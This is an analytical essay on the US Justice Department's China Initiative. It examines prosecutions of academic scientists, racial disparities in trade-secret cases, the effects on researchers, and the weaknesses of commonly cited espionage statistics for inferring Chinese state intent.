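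### Goals, quotas and drift

The Department of Justice's fact sheet on the program lists ten goals. The first was to identify the most important trade-secret cases and give investigators enough resources to pursue them. Other goals included protecting telephone networks and finding bribery by Chinese companies that competed with American ones. The department also wanted a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", its term for researchers in laboratories, universities and the defense industry whom China was co-opting to transfer technology. The fact sheet mentions 5G networks but not AI, and none of the goals concerns grant applications or tax returns.

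The Justice Department reasoned, in a statement held by the National Security Archive, that China now used its intelligence services and their methods against American companies as well as the government. Xu's conviction later showed that it sometimes did. But the idea of a "non-traditional collector" could also cover a professor who had never met an intelligence officer.

John Demers, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, led the China Initiative with a senior FBI official, five US attorneys (the chief federal prosecutors in their districts) and other department leaders. In 2020 Demers said he wanted all 94 districts to bring cases of Chinese espionage or theft, according to a letter from civil rights groups quoted in an article on CSET's website. Margaret Lewis, a law professor at Seton Hall University, says in the article that naming an initiative puts pressure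 on officers to find cases that fit it. In a district with no Chinese spies, that pressure might lead officers to pursue a professor with a summer job in Beijing.

FBI director Christopher Wray said in a statement reproduced by the USC US-China Institute that the bureau, which did much of the investigating, was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case nearly every ten hours. That is almost 900 cases a year, of which only a small fraction led to charges.

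In December 2021, MIT Technology Review published a database of 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Its reporters built the database from the department's announcements and court records, as The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* explains. They had to decide which cases to include because the department had never defined what made a case part of the program.

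Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", usually a failure to disclose foreign ties. Such cases made up about half of the new ones in 2020. Nearly 90% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors had convicted about a quarter of the defendants. Many of the others were awaiting trial or living in China, so their prosecutions hadn't necessarily failed.

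### How a summer job becomes a fraud charge

Joining a talent program is not a crime. Suppose a materials scientist at a university in Arizona agrees to spend two months each summer at a university in Wuhan for a salary and a small laboratory. The scientist leaves the outside work section of the Arizona university's annual form blank. So far this is probably a matter for the Arizona university, which could reprimand or dismiss the scientist for breaking its rules.

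The university then applies for a federal grant to support the scientist's research. The funding agency wants to know about other jobs and grants so it can judge whether the scientist has enough time for the project and whether someone else is already paying for the same work. If the scientist doesn't mention Wuhan, prosecutors can charge a false statement, which carries up to five years in prison. They have to prove that the scientist knowingly and willfully made a false statement in a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, and that the statement was material, meaning it could have influenced a decision the agency had to make.

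Because the application and the money move electronically, prosecutors can add wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. They need to prove a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, and might argue that the agency would have refused the grant if it had known about the Wuhan job. Leaving the Chinese salary off a tax return is a separate crime, and so is failing to report a foreign bank account holding more than $10,000.

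One hidden job can lead to a long indictment when it involves several forms and payments, and none of the charges requires a stolen secret. Prosecutors argue that concealment matters even without theft. According to *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative* (Thomas, 2021), they saw it as part of a systematic effort by the Chinese government to exploit American research. But the forms can prove only that a scientist concealed something, so evidence of a Chinese government plan has to come from elsewhere.

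### Anming Hu

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first professor to go on trial under the China Initiative. FBI agents began investigating him in 2018 because they suspected him of economic espionage and secret membership in Thousand Talents, but neither suspicion proved correct. The lead agent admitted in court that he had used Google Translate to read the Chinese articles that prompted the investigation, and that he had believed Hu when he denied belonging to Thousand Talents. According to the article on CSET's website, the agent also pressed Hu to attend a conference in Beijing and report back on the program, but Hu refused.

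The investigation continued until agents found a different problem. Hu had a part-time contract with Beijing University of Technology while working on NASA projects, and Congress bars NASA from spending money on collaboration with China without special authorization. The contract paid about $4,700 a month for at least two months a year. Prosecutors charged him with three counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements, but did not allege that he had taken any secrets. The charges together carried up to 75 years in prison.

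The jury deadlocked in June 2021, and in September Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu instead of allowing a second trial. Varlan thought Hu might not have understood the rules. The university's disclosure form gave payments of more than $10,000 as an example of what to report, and two months at Hu's Beijing salary came to about $9,400. Hu had also volunteered information about his Chinese collaborators when preparing a NASA application, but staff at the university and a NASA laboratory deleted the references. Varlan also ruled that NASA had lost no property, since Hu did the research it paid for. He found no evidence that Hu had used Chinese money, equipment or facilities for that research, according to Axios' *Chinese researcher accused of spying under China Initiative acquitted of charges* (2021).

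The university had fired Hu after his arrest, when he could not renew his permission to work in the United States. Within hours of the acquittal, it said it was open to rehiring him.

### Franklin Tao

The case against Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, began with a false accusation. A visiting scholar who was angry about the authorship of a paper demanded $300,000 from Tao and threatened to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy". When Tao ignored the demand, the scholar sent the FBI an anonymous tip and later impersonated other people to make more allegations. In the appeals court's majority opinion, *United States of America v. Feng Tao*, Moritz (2024) says that the FBI found no evidence of espionage.

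Agents found that Tao had applied to the Changjiang Scholars program and won an appointment at Fuzhou University. The draft contract was for five years of full-time work, although he already had a full-time job in Kansas. He asked a colleague about splitting his time between two universities, but pretended that the second was in Germany. In September 2018 he left the disclosure section of the Kansas form blank. That December he flew to China, where he spent most of his time until his arrest in August 2019.

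Prosecutors charged Tao with ten counts of wire fraud and false statements, but not with taking secrets. They dropped two counts before the trial, and in April 2022 the jury acquitted him of four and convicted him of four. Judge Julie Robinson then threw out the three fraud convictions because the government had not proved a scheme to take money or property from the university or the agencies. In July 2024 the appeals court overturned the last conviction, for a false statement on the form. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation had already approved Tao's grants when he filled in the form, and the university applied for nothing more on his behalf afterward, so his false answer could not have influenced a funding decision.

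One appeals judge dissented, arguing that it was enough for the answer to be the kind of information the agencies would want. The evidence that Tao deceived his employer is strong, but the university could have dealt with that itself, and the FBI had started out looking for a spy.

### Gang Chen

Gang Chen led the mechanical engineering department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Federal agents arrested him at home in January 2021. They accused him of not disclosing seven affiliations with Chinese universities and government bodies when he applied for $2.7 million from the Energy Department, according to WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists*. Prosecutors did not allege that he had stolen any secrets.

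Prosecutors did, however, question Chen's loyalty. Andrew Lelling, the US attorney for Massachusetts and one of the program's five leading prosecutors, said the allegations suggested that Chen's conduct was about "loyalty to China" as well as greed. Chen was an American citizen. Prosecutors had also pointed to about $19 million from a university in Shenzhen, but MIT's president explained that the money was for a collaboration with the institute, not for Chen personally.

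A year later prosecutors dropped every charge because they could no longer prove their case. Energy Department officials had reportedly told them that the application form did not require Chen to disclose the affiliations and that the department would have funded him anyway. Prosecutors might have learned this by asking the department before they arrested him.

### Charles Lieber

Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist without Chinese ancestry, is the only one of these four professors whose convictions stood. He had joined Thousand Talents through a university in Wuhan, which agreed to pay him up to $50,000 a month and gave him more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. In 2018 he told Defense Department investigators that nobody had ever asked him to take part in the program. He had also left Chinese income off his tax returns and failed to report a Chinese bank account.

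A jury convicted Lieber on all six counts in December 2021. The government had not accused him of passing on secrets. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine. Prosecutors had a much stronger case against Lieber than against the other three because he had lied when asked directly and had not reported taxable income. In 2025 he took a full-time post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

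The Wire China observed that prosecutors accused both Lieber and Chen of complicity in China's theft of American technology, although the charges concerned undisclosed ties. That mismatch is the clearest way the China Initiative inflated its cases. Lieber's contract shows that a Chinese university would pay a great deal for part of a famous scientist's time, but the talent programs' published terms already show that.

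### Charges, names and sentences

The cases of four well-known professors cannot show how the government usually treats people it accuses of stealing trade secrets. In *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021), the lawyer Andrew Chongseh Kim examined all the available cases under the act from 1996 to 2020, 190 in all, with 276 defendants. The Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans, sponsored the research. Court files rarely record race, so Kim and his assistants inferred it from defendants' names. They excluded pending cases from the conviction results.

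| | Western names | Chinese names | All Asian names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not convicted, or convicted only of false statements or similar offenses | 11% | 25% | 26% |
| Received a summons instead of being arrested | 62% | 22% | 31% |
| Denied bail | 1.6% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Went to prison if convicted | 51% | 80% | 75% |
| Average sentence if convicted | 12 months | 27 months | 23 months |
| Justice Department publicized the charges | 51% | 83% | 80% |

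A third of Asian American defendants, excluding known foreign citizens, were not convicted of any serious crime. Kim describes them as possibly falsely accused, but acknowledges that prosecutors may drop a case against a guilty person when a judge excludes key evidence. He also could not account for the value of what defendants stole, so some of the gap in sentences may reflect more serious thefts. The bail figures are harder to justify on the evidence he collected, since only one of the 249 defendants released on bail fled.

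Even so, prosecutors convicted about three quarters of the defendants with Chinese names of trade-secret theft or another serious offense. The study therefore suggests that most of the accusations had substance, although Chinese and other Asian defendants faced weaker ones more often than others did. It also shows that the disparity began before the China Initiative started in 2018. People of Chinese descent made up 16% of defendants until 2008 and a majority from 2009.

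Investigators concentrated on professors, but Kim found that only 3% of cases alleged theft from universities or government research institutions. Academic scientists publish most of their work, so they have fewer trade secrets to steal than companies do.

### The National Institutes of Health inquiries

Many more scientists came under suspicion from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), their main funder, than from prosecutors. In August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, wrote to American universities about undisclosed foreign funding and influence in research. The NIH then asked universities about particular scientists, and the universities investigated them. According to *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), the known inquiries had covered at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions by July 2021, and about 90% involved money or activities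 in China.

The magazine Science reported that 54 scientists had lost their jobs by June 2020, a figure cited in the Committee of 100's report. Science later counted 103 job losses among 246 scientists by early 2023. Few of these scientists faced criminal charges. Some had probably broken disclosure rules, which are important because an agency that doesn't know about a foreign grant may pay for the same research twice. But a university worried about losing its federal money had good reason to let someone go without proof, and no jury would review its decision.

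The Cleveland Clinic fired Qing Wang, a researcher, the day after the FBI arrested him for allegedly concealing money he received from a Chinese talent program. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2021. Wang's lawyer said that both the clinic and the NIH had been told about the money and that the NIH had looked in the wrong place.

Lelling, the Massachusetts prosecutor, welcomed the fear that the NIH's letters caused, saying in 2020 that "you want a little bit of fear out there" to make people aware of the problem. *Pandora's Box*, an article on the politicization of health research, reports that in 2024 a later NIH director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian researchers, which she called an unintended consequence.

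### Whether enforcement sent scientists to China

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these scientists, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, and most of that group said they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms.

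These percentages are probably too high for Chinese American scientists as a whole. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group formed in response to Chen's arrest, commissioned the survey, and frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer it. In a 2022 preprint, Xie and colleagues warned that the likely biases would exaggerate the program's harm, although two similar surveys had produced comparable results. Respondents also had other reasons to be afraid. Anti-Asian violence worried almost as many of them as government investigations did, and 83% had experienced insults outside work in the previous year.

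To count scientists who actually left, rather than those who only considered it, the researchers searched a database of scientific papers for people with Chinese surnames who had first published from an American institution and later from one abroad. They found 19,955 such moves between 2010 and 2021. Departures rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, according to SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain*, a summary of the paper. The share of departing scientists who went to China grew from 48% in 2010 (about 430 people) to 67% in 2021 (about 1,760).

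But by 2018 the number of scientists moving to China had already climbed to three to five times its level in the late 2000s, depending on their field and seniority. China was offering more money, better laboratories and more prestige throughout the period, and the pandemic disrupted careers and travel near its end. Some of the increase after 2018 would therefore have happened without any prosecutions. The number who left was also small compared with the number who stayed, as the researchers stressed.

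Jia and colleagues designed a better test of the effect of enforcement. They compared 35,140 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. The scientists with Chinese collaborators were more productive throughout, but their lead shrank after 2018, as would be expected if the NIH inquiries did harm. Relative to the other group, their output of biomedical papers fell by about 2% and citations of those papers fell by about 10%. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic.

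The researchers also found "suggestive evidence" that scientists with Chinese collaborators became more likely to leave the United States. In interviews, scientists said they had become reluctant to start projects with colleagues in China and had switched to other topics, which made them somewhat less productive. The study covers biology and medicine, so the effect in AI could be larger or smaller.

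The best-known AI researcher to leave is Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who went on to lead Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. An article thanking Donald Trump and the China Initiative for sending scientists like Zhu home circulated widely on Chinese social media. Its popularity is evidence of how some people in China saw the program, but not of why Zhu left.

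Enforcement probably drove some scientists to China who would otherwise have stayed in the United States, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how many. This makes it harder to infer China's intentions from the movement of scientists, because a researcher who leaves Los Angeles for China out of fear of the FBI adds to China's strength in AI without the Chinese government having done anything.

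### The government's defense

Wray insisted that Chinese theft "isn't a rumor or a baseless accusation", and several convictions support this. UMC pleaded guilty and a jury convicted Xu Yanjun while the program was running. A married couple who worked as researchers at a children's hospital in Ohio also pleaded guilty to stealing its research secrets to sell through a company in China.

The conviction of Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola, shows that not every prosecution involving a talent program was for a paperwork offense. In April 2021 a jury found the chemist guilty of economic espionage for stealing formulas for coatings that line drink cans. The formulas were for a new company in China, which the Chinese government supported with grants that included a Thousand Talents award. The officials who made the award may not have known about the theft, and can linings have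 little to do with AI.

Supporters also defend the disclosure cases. The Washington Examiner's *China on campus* (2021) describes Thousand Talents as exploiting the openness of American universities to acquire advanced research. On this view, the government needs scientists to fill out disclosure forms honestly because it has no other way to find out who has divided loyalties or a duplicate laboratory. This is a good argument for requiring disclosure and punishing serious lies, but a weaker one for threatening people with decades in prison when the rules were as unclear as they were for Hu.

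### Why the Justice Department dropped the name

By 2021 the criticism had spread beyond defense lawyers. That September, 177 Stanford faculty members asked the attorney general to end the program. The president of the American Physical Society wanted the department to stop concentrating on disclosure, drop China from the program's name and review past cases for violations of due process. Even Lelling, who had charged both Lieber and Chen, wrote at the end of the year that the program had drifted and, in some significant ways, lost its focus. The program had become so controversial that in two cases prosecutors asked judges to bar any mention of it in court, according to ASEE Prism (2022), an engineering magazine.

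Matthew Olsen, who took over the National Security Division in late 2021, announced the end of the China Initiative on February 23, 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said that grouping cases under the name had helped create "a harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to conduct related to China, or viewed people with ties to China differently. He also mentioned the effect on scientists and the loss of trust among the communities that the Chinese government targets. A broader strategy covering China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would replace the program.

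Olsen said he believed that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions, and he did not say that racial bias had affected any case. But he described his review as forward-looking, and nothing in the speech indicates that he had compared how prosecutors treated Chinese and other defendants, as Kim had tried to do. His statement is a senior official's judgment about motives and does not explain the disparities Kim reported.

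Olsen's biggest change was to the handling of academic cases. His division would supervise them and consider whether there was good evidence of intent and materiality and a real connection to national or economic security. Scientists who voluntarily corrected earlier omissions would be less likely to face charges. Hu's case had already failed on intent and Chen's apparently on materiality. An appeals court later overturned Tao's last conviction, also on materiality. In other areas, Olsen promised to be "relentless" in defending the country from China.

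The decision drew criticism from both sides. *The China Initiative must end*, an editorial published the next day, predicted that retiring the name would make little difference because the department was not closing any of its roughly 2,000 open cases. In *Department of Justice Announces the End of the China Initiative*, Ziemnick wrote for the conservative National Association of Scholars that President Biden had faced pressure to end the program since before he took office. Republicans in Congress argued that the department was giving up its focus on the most serious threat for the sake of appearances.

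Olsen's speech supports part of their argument. He said that China "stands apart" from other hostile countries, and a government could reasonably give its largest problem a dedicated program. A named program can also keep money and staff on difficult cases that take years. But dropping the name does not appear to have stopped prosecutors from pursuing trade-secret theft. They charged Linwei Ding and Chenguang Gong in 2024 and won theft convictions against both.

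### Attempts at revival

In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted 237 to 180 for a bill to create a similar program called the CCP Initiative, after the Chinese Communist Party. The bill did not pass the Senate. In 2025 House Republicans tried again through the Justice Department's budget, and Asian American and academic groups lobbied against them. The China Initiative had not formally returned by June 2026, but Samson (2026) reported in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* that immigration lawyers and civil rights advocates were arguing that the Trump administration had quietly rebuilt it without the name.

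Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who had defended Gang Chen, told an Asian American Scholar Forum panel that month that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, reports that Fisher had seen a large increase in federal and state investigations of researchers linked to China. Agents had searched some of his clients' homes and stopped others at the border. Most of the investigations had not led to charges. A defense lawyer known for winning such a case will hear from many people under investigation, so Fisher's experience is better evidence that the investigations exist than of how fast their number is growing.

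The University of Michigan has become a center of the dispute. Danhao Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the university, died by suicide in March 2026, shortly after federal officers questioned him. The timing does not establish why he died, but his death increased the alarm among Chinese researchers. The World Socialist Web Site, a left-wing outlet that opposes the prosecutions, reports in *Campus police report sheds new light on suicide* (2026) that the Trump administration has also prosecuted five Chinese researchers at the university. Several of these cases concerned biological material that researchers had allegedly brought or sent into the United States, such as a crop fungus and samples related to roundworms, rather than American technology taken to China.

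If prosecutors return to disclosure cases, they may find them easier to win because the National Science Foundation now requires a certification about malign talent programs. A false certification is much closer to Lieber's lie to investigators than to Hu's omission from an ambiguous form.

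## What the number of cases can and cannot prove

The China Initiative led to fewer than a hundred known cases, but the figures people quote about Chinese espionage are much larger. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) lists four of the most common in a February summary: a new FBI case every 12 hours, a benefit to China in 80% of economic espionage prosecutions, 224 espionage incidents since 2000, and losses of up to $600 billion a year. These figures measure suspicions, charges, news reports and money, so the Chinese government's intentions can only be inferred from them, if at all.

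### Investigations and prosecutions

The FBI's figure is a later version of the rate Christopher Wray gave in a speech on July 7, 2020, at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. He said the FBI was opening a new China-related case every ten hours. According to the transcript, Mead and Wray's *The Threat Posed by the Chinese Government and the Chinese Communist Party* (2020), the FBI had nearly 5,000 active counterintelligence cases, almost half of them related to China. More than a thousand of the China cases involved actual or attempted theft of technology, and over a thousand involved other things. If new cases had the same mix as open ones, the FBI was opening a technology case roughly every 20 hours.

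By January 2022 the interval Wray gave between new cases had grown to 12 hours, or about 730 cases a year. He also said that "over 2,000" investigations focused on the Chinese government's attempts to steal information and technology. He was more likely describing much the same total more loosely than reporting that technology cases had doubled in 18 months while the FBI opened fewer cases overall. An investigation shows only that the FBI suspected someone, and Anming Hu, whom it investigated, turned out not to be a spy.

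Wray's other figure, a 1,300% rise in economic espionage cases linked to China over a decade, depends heavily on the starting number. Going from 5 cases to 70, for example, is a 1,300% rise.

El Imparcial's *FBI asegura haber neutralizado a 113 espías en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that the FBI claims to have neutralized 113 spies and expelled 62 Chinese agents in 2026, and that counterintelligence arrests rose by 53%. Arrests and expulsions come at the end of an investigation, so comparing these newest figures with Wray's rate can't show whether Chinese spying has grown.

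In the last update to its China Initiative page, the Department of Justice (2021) wrote that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions "allege conduct that would benefit the Chinese state" and that around 60% of trade-secret theft cases had "at least some nexus to China". Two years earlier, the department had put these shares at more than 90% and more than two thirds for cases since 2011. Its officials acknowledged then that not every case included proof that Beijing had directed the theft (Hsu and Nakashima, 2019, *Trial of Houston businessman stirs debate over U.S. crackdown*). The shares may have fallen because the department changed the period it was counting.

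The 80% figure counts allegations, so an acquittal would not lower it. It also leaves out most trade secret theft, since one American company stealing from another for its own profit is not economic espionage.

The 60% figure also covers ordinary theft, and a "nexus" to China can be very loose. Adam Hickey, a Justice Department official, described the earlier version of this figure as "at least a geographical nexus to China", according to The Washington Times (2020). An engineer who steals files to start a business in Shenzhen would qualify even if he never met an official. Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* found that more than 90% of the prosecutions it examined involved no foreign entity. Both findings could be true, since they may cover different periods and a case can have a link to China without involving a foreign entity.

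These percentages are also based on few cases. Syracuse University's data service, TRAC, counted only 22 prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act between 2013 and April 2019. With so few cases, three or four more can change a percentage a lot.

### The list of 224 incidents

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compiled the list of incidents from public reports. The list includes hacking, spying on the government and covert influence as well as commercial theft. It leaves out smuggling, espionage against American companies in China, and more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits by American companies against Chinese entities.

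Of the four figures, CSIS's provides the most evidence of state involvement. Where CSIS could identify the actor and the intent, 49% of incidents directly involved Chinese military or government employees, and 41% involved private Chinese citizens. CSIS also found that 54% of incidents targeted commercial technology and 29% targeted military technology. But these percentages don't show how many of the incidents targeting commercial technology involved government employees.

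The 224 entries in the CSIS list range from the F-35 fighter jet to rice seeds and garden irrigation. One concerns David Yen Lee, who took trade secrets from the American paint company Valspar and intended to deliver them to a Japanese company, Nippon Paint, in Shanghai, where he had accepted a job as a vice president. Some entries are duplicates. Those for April 2005 and April 2006 describe the theft of the same Space Shuttle data from NASA in identical words, and two others describe one hacking campaign against 23 gas pipeline companies. These duplicates hardly change the total, but they show that the list isn't a careful census. CSIS calls it "more anecdotal than we would like" and thinks it probably understates the problem.

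According to CSIS, 69% of the incidents came to light after Xi Jinping took office, or about 14 a year compared with 5 a year before. CSIS attributes part of the change to Xi, saying he redirected Chinese spying toward long-term national goals. But it warns that the increase could also reflect more public reporting, because the US government became more willing to name China.

CSIS considers a brief drop in reported incidents more interesting. The number fell sharply after Xi and President Obama agreed in 2015 to restrict commercial espionage by their governments, but it recovered within a year. If Chinese hackers stopped because their president had made a promise, the state controlled a good part of the hacking. But the IP Commission (2017), a private American group formed to study intellectual property theft, thought that attacks might have been declining since about 2014, and that Chinese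 military hackers might have become more selective and discreet. Even if the state did stop the hacking, that would be evidence that it controlled the hackers, not that it planned to overtake anyone in AI.

People also misquote the list. The House committee correctly dated the 224 incidents to between 2000 and 2023. The headline of *House report* (2025), a Bradford Era story about the committee's summary, put them all in "three years", which makes the rate seem eight times as high.

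### Where $600 billion comes from

The IP Commission estimated in 2017 that intellectual property theft cost the American economy between $225 billion and $600 billion a year, a total it reached by adding three parts.

| Part | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | $29 billion | $29 billion | 20% of $143 billion in fake goods, assumed to replace real sales |
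| Pirated software | $18 billion | $18 billion | 0.1% of American GDP |
| Stolen trade secrets | $180 billion | $540 billion | 1% to 3% of American GDP |
| Total | $227 billion | $587 billion | |

Trade secrets make up about four fifths of the low total and more than nine tenths of the high one. The trade secret figures are based on a 2014 report by the accounting firm PwC and CREATe.org, which promotes intellectual property protection. *How to Safeguard Trade Secrets* (Passman, 2014) describes the report's estimate as covering the United States and other advanced economies. The estimate includes theft by anyone, so it counts both Chinese espionage and a salesperson taking a customer list to a local competitor.

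The report's researchers based their figure on estimates for other illicit activities, such as tax evasion, drug trafficking and corruption, rather than on a count of thefts. They assumed that trade-secret theft was of a similar size. *Trade Secrets*, a 2021 paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, objects that the only thing these activities have in common is that they are illegal. It adds that the researchers chose four of their eight comparisons because those fell between 1% and 3%. If the losses were 3% of GDP, American companies would also lose more to theft each year than the country spends on research and development, about 2.5%. That is hard to believe, though not impossible, since customer lists and marketing plans are trade secrets too. Pamela Passman, who ran CREATe.org, acknowledged that the losses are difficult to measure but defended the method as giving a "reasonable" estimate,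 according to GE's *Companies Mobilizing Against Trade Secret Theft*.

The CIGI paper gives a much lower figure of about $2 billion a year in cross-border losses. It takes the share of inventory that American retailers lose to shoplifters, dishonest employees and suppliers, about 1.62%, and applies it to the $128.75 billion that Americans earned in 2019 by licensing intellectual property abroad. This is also a guess, because a company can use a stolen design for years, unlike a shoplifter who takes a coat once, and companies often refuse to license their best secrets. In 2010 the US International Trade Commission asked companies about their losses and estimated that infringement in China cost them $48.2 billion, with a range from $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion. That estimate is specific to China, but many of the companies could not calculate their losses.

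In China IPR's *The 600 Billion Dollar China IP Echo Chamber* (2019), Mark Cohen, a former American intellectual property attaché in Beijing, traces how such numbers circulate. Officials were already quoting losses of $200 billion to $250 billion in the early 2000s, and Cohen admits he used the higher number to argue for a promotion. Customs seizures are weak evidence of who steals chip designs, because the goods American officers seized most often in 2017 were clothes, watches and shoes. Yet people who attribute most of today's total to China often rely on the fact that 87% of the counterfeit goods those officers seized came from China and Hong Kong. Cohen still thinks the large numbers reflect a real and sustained injury that is hard to calculate.

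By 2025 the House committee attributed annual losses of $300 billion to $600 billion to China alone, citing a 2021 report by an intelligence industry association. Even a perfect estimate would not show intent, because Google loses the same amount whether a thief wants to get rich or to help China win a race.

### Who gets caught

All these counts depend on where investigators look. An FBI office with a squad for Chinese espionage will find more of it than one without, and an employer just briefed on Chinese spies may check a Chinese engineer's downloads first. The counts also depend on who is classed as a spy. A database of spies compiled by the Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, includes people who broke arms export laws, and they account for about two thirds of the offenses against the government. It lists 41 Taiwanese and 35 Russians identified between 1990 and 2019, though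 few people would conclude that Taiwan spies on the United States more than Russia does.

In a hypothetical region, 2,500 of the 10,000 engineers were born in China. In both groups, 0.2% steal trade secrets, so there are 5 thieves among the Chinese-born engineers and 15 among the others. Investigators watch the Chinese-born engineers closely, so prosecutors charge 60% of the thieves in that group but only 10% of those in the other.

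| | Chinese-born engineers | Other engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Thefts (0.2%) | 5 | 15 |
| Share that prosecutors charge | 60% | 10% |
| Expected cases | 3 | 1.5 |

Chinese-born engineers are a quarter of the workforce and no more likely to steal than anyone else, but two thirds of the cases involve them. A newspaper that had only the court records would probably report that they were six times as likely to steal.

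The same three cases could also result from much more theft. Suppose 15 of the 2,500 Chinese-born engineers steal, three times the rate of the others, but many are so careful that prosecutors charge only 20% of them. The expected number of cases is still three. Telling these situations apart requires knowing the actual share of thefts that prosecutors charge, and nobody knows it for either group.

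Many thefts probably stay hidden. The IP Commission points out that companies may not notice a theft and have little incentive to report one. Google discovered most of Ding's copying only after learning of his pitch in Beijing. Professional intelligence officers are harder to catch than engineers who use their own cloud accounts, so prosecutions probably include a larger share of amateurs and a smaller share of state operations than thefts as a whole. Racing could therefore be better hidden than ordinary theft, which is a reason for uncertainty but not evidence that the hidden operations exist.

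The amount of investigation also changes. In September 2025, 6,500 FBI employees were spending at least an hour a day on immigration work, according to an expert quoted by The Intercept (2026). Former senior agents told Marcus, in *‘Patel needs to wake up’*, that changes at the bureau were leaving the country vulnerable to espionage, and ITIF warned that American counterintelligence was losing capacity as Chinese theft intensified. Yet the FBI reported 53% more counterintelligence arrests. The total alone can't show whether spying increased, agents finished older cases, or they concentrated on cases that would lead to quick arrests.

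### How much one case should count

Suppose we did have a fair sample of thefts. We would still have to weigh each one by its likelihood ratio, which changes the odds of racing by simple multiplication:

new odds of racing = old odds × (probability of the evidence under racing ÷ probability under ordinary acquisition)

The ratios in this example are invented too. An engineer steals code to found a startup in China. A racing government might offer bigger subsidies and so attract a few more such thieves, but there would be plenty anyway, so the ratio might be 1.1. Starting from even odds, five independent cases of this kind give odds of 1.1⁵, or about 1.6 to 1, which raises the probability of racing from 50% to 62%.

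Suppose a court sees messages in which an intelligence officer orders the theft of an American company's most advanced AI model. Such a case could occur under ordinary acquisition, because a government that only wants to keep up may also steal from the leader. But if it is five times as likely under racing, this one case moves the odds of racing from even to 5 to 1, or 83%. It would take 17 independent startup thefts to have the same effect.

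Proof that a state ran an operation doesn't automatically justify such a high ratio. Xu Yanjun's case would get a much lower one, because a government that was only trying to catch up in aviation would also have employed him.

Hickey's argument about China's industrial plans has a similar weakness. He pointed out that prosecutions since 2015 had involved eight of the ten sectors in Made in China 2025, a plan for upgrading Chinese manufacturing, and called the plan "as much a road map to theft as it is guidance to innovate". But the plan's sectors include information technology, robotics, aircraft, ships, electrical equipment and farm machinery. Thieves who cared only about money would mostly steal from the same sectors, because that is where the valuable secrets are.

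Evidence can also lower the odds. The failed search for an official behind Ding's thefts lowers them slightly. Anyone who raises the odds with every indictment but ignores failed searches will end up too confident.

Multiplying the ratios also requires the cases to be independent. If one Chinese memory manufacturer hires a team from Samsung and five of the team take files, the five convictions share a cause. Once we know about the first theft, the other four are hardly surprising under either reading, so their ratios are close to 1 and the combined ratio stays near 1.1 instead of rising to 1.6. Unit 61398, a Chinese military hacking group, appears in at least three entries on the CSIS list. Those entries are good evidence about that unit, but they aren't three independent signs of a national strategy.

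Cases across a whole country can also share a cause. If the American chip controls of 2022 set off a wave of smuggling and theft, those cases would not be independent, however many companies were involved.

### Theft without a Chinese link

Thefts that don't involve China help estimate how common a suspicious detail is in other trade secret cases. Guy Galanti, an Israeli citizen, was a senior manager at an Arizona company that services and rebuilds chip-testing machines. Between January and August 2025, he secretly sent the operator of a competing Taiwanese company photos, information and software for a new design that let a testing machine find microscopic defects in glass wafers. The two men used encrypted messages, deleted emails and invented invoices to hide the scheme, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. In June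 2026, a judge sentenced Galanti to the roughly nine months he had already spent in custody and three years of supervised release.

Like the Chinese cases, Galanti's involved an insider, a foreign competitor, valuable chip technology and an elaborate effort to hide the theft. Nobody has suggested that Taiwan or Israel directed it. Thieves hide what they do because theft is illegal, so concealment by itself is almost no evidence that a government directed the theft.

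Peter Williams came much closer to serving a foreign state. Williams, an Australian who had been a general manager at an American defense contractor, sold eight components of hacking tools to Operation Zero, a broker in St. Petersburg, for cryptocurrency. The contractor had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. According to King & Spalding, the broker openly advertises to customers that include the Russian government. In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, and the US government announced sanctions against the broker the same day, according to the law firm Steptoe.

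Williams must have realized that a hostile government might use the tools, but his crime was theft of trade secrets for money. The Russian state may have benefited without asking for anything, because a private broker guessed what the state would buy. Some Chinese cases may work the same way. The Williams case also shows that a thief who only wants money can seriously harm national security, so a theft can be harmful even without state direction.

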